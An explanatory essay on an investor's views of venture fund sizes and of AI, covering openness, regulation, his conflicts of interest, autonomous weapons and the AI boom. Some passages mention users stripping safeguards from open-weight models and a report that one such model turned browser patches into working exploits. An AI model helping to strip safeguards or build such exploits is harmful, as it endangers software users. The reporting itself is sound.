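Harrison went further in an October 2022 episode of 20VC, titled after his prediction that 75% of active investors would disappear within a few years. The topics listed in the show notes include the death of "so so" firms, the rise of giant asset managers, and whether larger funds would lower returns. The notes don't include a calculation behind the 75%.

His likely reasons are in *The Death of a Venture Fund*, an essay he had published that May. He had asked people what could kill a venture firm, and they named poor performance, failure to plan for succession, and internal politics. Performance comes first because limited partners won't keep funding a firm that doesn't return money. Succession is harder when founders choose a particular partner and care little about the firm's name. Harrison revisited the essay after two of one firm's four general partners left suddenly.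 The firm's latest fund looked poor, but no worse than other funds invested mostly in 2021, so the departures seemed more important to him than the returns.

It is unclear whether the forecast came true. "Active" could mean a firm that made one investment in a year or one that raised a new fund, and "a few years" has no fixed end. Firms also take years to close. One that raised money in 2021 could invest it for three to five years, then manage those investments for several more, even if no limited partner would ever back it again.

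The evidence in Harrison's 2026 essays is mostly about concentration. He reported that five firms took about 73% of the money limited partners committed in the first quarter of 2026, and that 72% of limited partners said they were reducing their venture allocations. These figures suggest that many firms will struggle to raise another fund, which fits the direction of his forecast. But they don't measure how many firms have stopped investing, so they can't confirm a fall of 75%, or even of half.

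### The case for large funds

In *The Case for Scaling Venture*, Torenberg (2026) made the opposing argument from inside a16z, the firm with the most to gain from it. He wrote that about 150 companies a year now reach $100 million in revenue, up from about 15, and that the biggest winners are far larger than before. Many also need enormous sums early on for computing equipment, laboratories or factories. He accepted the saying that fund size is strategy, which he credits to the investor Mike Maples and which Harrison often repeats, but added that fund size is also a bet on how large companies can become.

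He also argued that choosing a good company is no longer enough. Thousands of firms compete for the best founders, who can pick investors that offer recruiting, legal help and introductions to customers or governments. A large firm can pay for those services out of its fees. He pointed out that some firms had multiplied a $1 billion fund more than tenfold, although a well-known investor used to say that even tripling one was impossible.

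Torenberg is persuasive about companies that need a lot of capital. One of his examples is Anduril, the company Harrison admires most, which developed weapons with its own money and could hardly have done so on a small seed round. He is less convincing when he notes that nearly every great technology company is backed by a large firm, because large firms invest in so many companies that they would own part of most winners anyway, and some bought in late at high prices. Kaji compared funds from 2000 to 2020 and found that those under $250 million had the potential to outperform significantly, though he cautioned that the later funds might be too young to judge.

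The two men disagree less than their tone suggests. Torenberg concedes that investors overfunded companies in 2021, and he expects small specialist firms to prosper alongside very large ones. Both think the firms in between are in trouble. Harrison puts his former employer Index in this "dead zone", but he admits that Index was about to make more than $13 billion in gains in 2025 from companies such as Wiz and Robinhood, which doesn't fit the theory well.

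He has also said that he isn't firmly for or against any one strategy. In *Different Strokes For Different Folks*, he compared two fundraises announced in the same week, General Catalyst's $8 billion and the $350 million raised by Chemistry, a new firm co-founded by his friend Mark Goldberg. He praised both, and thought the only stupid mistake was failing to see that the firms had different strategies. General Catalyst was moving into lending and had bought a hospital, which gave it more places to use its money. Chemistry's three partners planned to make only two or three investments each per year.

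He isn't always so even-handed. In 2025 he complained that asset managers taking "pretend risk" with other people's money now largely defined the industry. That year he still maintained that the large-fund strategy wasn't bad in itself, but he objected to its supporters being so loud that founders and smaller investors had begun to treat it as the only way to build a company.

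## What has he said about artificial intelligence?

In 2023, Harrison argued that a few companies were closing off AI research and might use safety rules to hold back competitors. A year later he saw merits on both sides and complained that investors were defending whatever they owned. In 2026 he defended autonomous weapons and warned about the amount of money going into AI companies.

### How AI research closed up

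*The Openness of AI* (Harrison, Mulyar and colleagues, 2023) traces the change mainly through OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to publish its research and share any patents. By 2017 its leaders had decided that a non-profit couldn't raise enough money for the computing power they needed. In 2019 they set up a company that could take outside investment but capped investors' returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, about half of it as credit for its cloud service.

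In 2020, OpenAI researchers showed that language models improve predictably as they get larger and train on more data, which made money matter even more. The four authors thought the need for money led to secrecy. Investors expect a return, so the company has to beat its competitors, and publishing its methods would help them. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, training data and training method.

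Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change. He also thought it would be obvious within a few years that releasing powerful AI openly was unwise. Harrison and his co-authors quoted both remarks, so their readers could see that OpenAI had a safety argument as well as a commercial one.

The authors wrote that safety is "better marketing" but that competition may be the more powerful incentive. They thought Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, probably had good intentions. But its staff treated knowledge of how to build powerful AI as dangerous, which gave them a moral reason to keep trade secrets. The authors also criticised Stability AI, a self-described champion of openness, for exaggerating its part in creating the image generator Stable Diffusion.

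The harsher claims come from people they quoted. Amjad Masad, chief executive of the coding company Replit, said big AI companies benefit from public anxiety about their products. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, called concentration of power the main risk from AI.

### Who gains from regulation

Harrison and his co-authors wrote that regulation can sometimes limit concentrated power, and gave the example of seven companies that agreed at a White House meeting in May 2023 to let the public evaluate their systems. But they thought regulation had often protected established companies from new ones. A safety audit that costs $2 million, for example, would hardly matter to Microsoft but could use up a startup's budget for the year.

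Their evidence that this was happening in AI is thin. They cited $94 million of lobbying in early 2023, but that total covered many other companies, universities and trade associations as well as OpenAI. They also described OpenAI pressing European officials to weaken their AI rules. That doesn't fit well with a plan to shut out rivals through strict regulation, unless OpenAI wanted the strict rules to apply mostly to others.

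Harrison was blunter when he wrote alone. Contrary Research published his short essay *From Open Internet to Closed AI* in November 2023, the week Britain held an AI safety summit and days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. He compared AI with the internet of the 1990s, when internet providers, media companies and AOL lobbied for more control and largely failed. This time, he thought, the establishment was "pulling ahead". He described the leading AI companies as the most dogmatic lobbyists for regulation and accused them of making it harder for newer companies to follow them.

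Harrison also reported in the essay that startups were arguing the new requirements would hurt smaller companies. He cited the analyst Ben Thompson, who had noted that the early winners in AI seemed most eager to alarm Washington. He also described a letter in which investors and founders from a16z, Meta, Replit and elsewhere urged Biden to keep AI open and competitive, but he did not say that he had signed it. He ended by writing that "the jury is still out" on whether AI would stay open.

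He overstated the parallel with the internet when he called it "near-perfect". The largest protests against the copyright bills came in 2012, well after the decade he was describing. Net neutrality, another of his examples, is a regulation that stops internet providers from favouring some websites over others. If it helped keep the internet open, regulation can restrain big companies as well as protect them, and the details of each rule matter more than his essay suggests.

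### What openness is meant to protect

People use "open" to mean different things in this debate. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and run the model. Open source in the strict sense also requires the code and information about the training data. Harrison and his co-authors wanted developers to publish both data and code. Yet their main example of an open large company was Meta, which released its Llama model for research only and did not publish the training data.

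They argued that outsiders need openness to check a model. Researchers who can't see what GPT-4 learned from will struggle to find its biases or repeat its results. Openness also reduces dependence on a single company, whose data leak or bad decision would affect everyone using its model. And it would let artists, writers and websites see whether a developer had trained on their work. They also wanted developers to pay these people, but a developer who gives a model away may have little revenue to share.

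Their most ambitious argument was that if language shapes how people think, and a few companies' models produce much of what people read, those companies could influence thought. They cited Wittgenstein and Orwell, though they admitted that an effect on everyone's idea of reality was probably "a ways off". The worry about censorship doesn't really depend on this theory, because a company with a very popular model can make it avoid a subject. Harrison discussed the limits of language again in his October 2023 talk for MLOps Community.

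Harrison and his co-authors wanted a democratic process for deciding what models may say, with different models for different groups of people. They also wanted models to run offline on cheap computers. To show that this was realistic, they pointed to Vicuna, a chatbot that university researchers trained for $300. But the researchers started from Llama and used 70,000 user conversations with ChatGPT, so the $300 excludes the far larger sums that Meta and OpenAI had already spent.

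### His own place on the cap table

In 2024, John Luttig, a partner at Founders Fund, wrote that open-source AI would lose money for its developers, give users a worse product and endanger national security. Harrison responded in *The Tail That Wags The Dog*, published in Investing 101. He granted that nine of the ten best models were then proprietary, and that releasing models freely would give hostile countries American technology. "There are merits to both open and closed AI," he wrote, in a passage he reprinted in his review of the year.

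Harrison was more interested in which investors owned stakes in which AI companies. Founders Fund had invested in OpenAI, as had Vinod Khosla, who called open models a security risk. Harrison put Khosla's stake at several billion dollars. On the other side, a16z defended open models and owned part of Mistral, which releases them, though it also had some OpenAI shares. Harrison quoted the investor Josh Wolfe, who said that a person's position "depends on where you sit on the cap table", the list of a company's shareholders.

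Harrison criticized SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety rules on the largest AI models. He wrote that he was "certainly no expert" on the merits, but called the bill "draconian, unnecessary" and thought it read as if OpenAI had written it to keep out competitors. OpenAI in fact publicly opposed the bill in August 2024, and the governor vetoed it the next month.

Wolfe's test also applies to Harrison. Two of his three co-authors on the 2023 report, Andriy Mulyar and Brandon Duderstadt, had founded Nomic, a startup that develops open models and tools for understanding AI. In *The Openness of AI*, his introduction to the report in the Investing 101 newsletter, Harrison explained that Contrary had led Nomic's seed round in 2022. Contrary had also joined a new round from Coatue, his former employer, and announced its investments the same week the report came out. Harrison,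 Mulyar and Duderstadt therefore all stood to gain if customers and developers turned to open AI.

A footnote to the report discloses Contrary's stakes in Nomic and Replit. It doesn't mention that Masad and Delangue, who supply much of the report's argument about concentrated power, had personally invested in Nomic. Harrison did name them as Nomic investors in his newsletter. The report also recommends GPT4All, a small model that runs on an ordinary computer, without mentioning that Nomic makes it.

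Harrison may well have believed in openness before he invested in Nomic, which is the order he recommends. He also had an interest on the other side, since his biography for the October 2023 talk also listed Cohere, which at the time sold access to closed models. But his 2024 essay, which goes through other investors' holdings in some detail, never mentions Nomic. Its one story from his own career is about an investor at another firm who spent years dismissing the security company Snyk. Coatue had invested in Snyk while Harrison worked there, so he had an interest in that argument too.

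### Models that nobody can recall

*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) argued that open models are more dangerous because a developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. A closed company can fix its model for everyone at once and cut off customers who misuse it. With an open model, users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can make them install a fix. Atkinson wanted the same rules on copyright, privacy and safety for open and closed developers, with a narrow exception for non-commercial research. He had been a lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, which releases unusually open models, so he was arguing against a former employer's approach.

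The danger has become more concrete since Harrison wrote his essays. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. In October, they trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

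Supporters of open models reply that cutting off access protects people less than it seems to. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) pointed out that a company can cut off only its own customers, who don't include the people it fears most. Many leading open models come from Chinese companies outside Washington's reach, and about two million open models are already online. Krikorian is chief technology officer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox and one of 35 companies that signed a July 2026 letter warning the US government not to restrict open models too tightly. Microsoft also signed, although Harrison and his co-authors had treated its money as a main cause of OpenAI's secrecy.

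Krikorian is right that new rules can't recall models already in circulation, but they could delay the next, more capable one, and a few months may be enough to repair a lot of software. His reply also doesn't refute most of Atkinson's legal argument, because a developer can release its weights and still follow copyright and privacy law. Harrison and his co-authors had suggested only that openness would make well-meaning people more capable too, which doesn't help much when an attacker needs to succeed only once.

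### Autonomous weapons

In his Investing 101 summary of the book about Anduril, Harrison defended the autonomous weapons the company sells. He argued that such weapons aren't new, because ships' Aegis missile defences have to respond faster than a person can. Whoever switches Aegis on, he added, remains responsible for what it does. He also thought it could be immoral to reject a machine that does a job better than people, and wrote that self-driving cars could save more than 40,000 lives a year. He repeated a question from Palmer Luckey, one of Anduril's founders, who asked what is so virtuous about a landmine that can't tell a school bus from a tank.

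Aegis shows that militaries have used autonomous weapons for decades, but it mostly deals with missiles and aircraft, which are far easier to identify than a fighter in a crowded town. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so Harrison's figure assumes that self-driving cars would prevent nearly all of those deaths. A landmine is also a low standard, since it doesn't identify its target at all.

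The Pentagon does have a policy for autonomous weapons, as Harrison suggested. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the policy, worried less about killer drones than about generals who trust their dashboards too much. Such a commander would still be responsible for switching on the weapon, but might have no good way to judge whether to use it.

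Harrison also wrote that it isn't a supplier's job to dictate what the government does with its technology, "ala Anthropic". Fortune (2026) had reported in March that Anthropic wouldn't let its Claude models be used in autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary barred contractors from using them in military work. Later that month, a federal court declared the measures against the company unlawful and blocked them, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*.

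Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a public statement quoted in the newsletter Memorandum that the most advanced AI was "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that using it this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. Aegis is a poor answer to this practical objection, because engineers designed it for one job and Claude is a general-purpose model. A manufacturer may know better than its customer where a product fails, and refusing to sell it for a dangerous use is different from setting military policy.

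Harrison has a better case on who should make the final decision. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) called leaving such rules to one company's board and founder "a regulatory vacuum", and warned that the company's withdrawal from military work would be dangerous too. But new laws could fill that vacuum, whereas Harrison's remark would leave the choice to the military within existing law.

His position is partly consistent with the one he held in 2023, when he also objected to companies setting the rules by themselves. But at that time he and his co-authors wanted to spread power widely, and worried about governments and technology companies controlling what people could say. His 2026 summary doesn't discuss domestic surveillance, the other use that Anthropic refused. Contrary's stake in Anduril also gives him a financial reason to prefer suppliers that leave these decisions to the Pentagon.

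### The AI boom

Harrison is more sceptical of AI as an investment. In his Investing 101 post for week 225, he compared the "AI mania" of 2026 with the boom that ended in 2022. Investors had told companies to spend heavily, then to save once the market fell, and few asked what they owed the companies they had misled. He thought investors were repeating the mistake. He wrote that people say "this time is different" before every great loss of capital, and that the AI boom was "likely no different".

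His examples from the last boom included two companies that wanted to let shoppers pay with one click and had together raised over $1 billion. One never made more than $600,000 in revenue and closed, and the other was sued by its largest customer. He also mentioned the cryptocurrency Luna, whose collapse wiped out $40 billion. For the current boom, he noted that some people had made money when the shoe company Allbirds switched to AI.

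This is a warning about investors' behaviour more than a forecast. Harrison didn't name an overpriced AI company or suggest when prices might fall, and he wrote that the outcome wasn't yet known. Contrary has profited from the boom, at least on paper, through its investment in Cursor. But by his argument, one successful sale wouldn't show that investors had been sensible about their other investments. He didn't expect them to examine their part in it even after a crash, because they hadn't in 2022.
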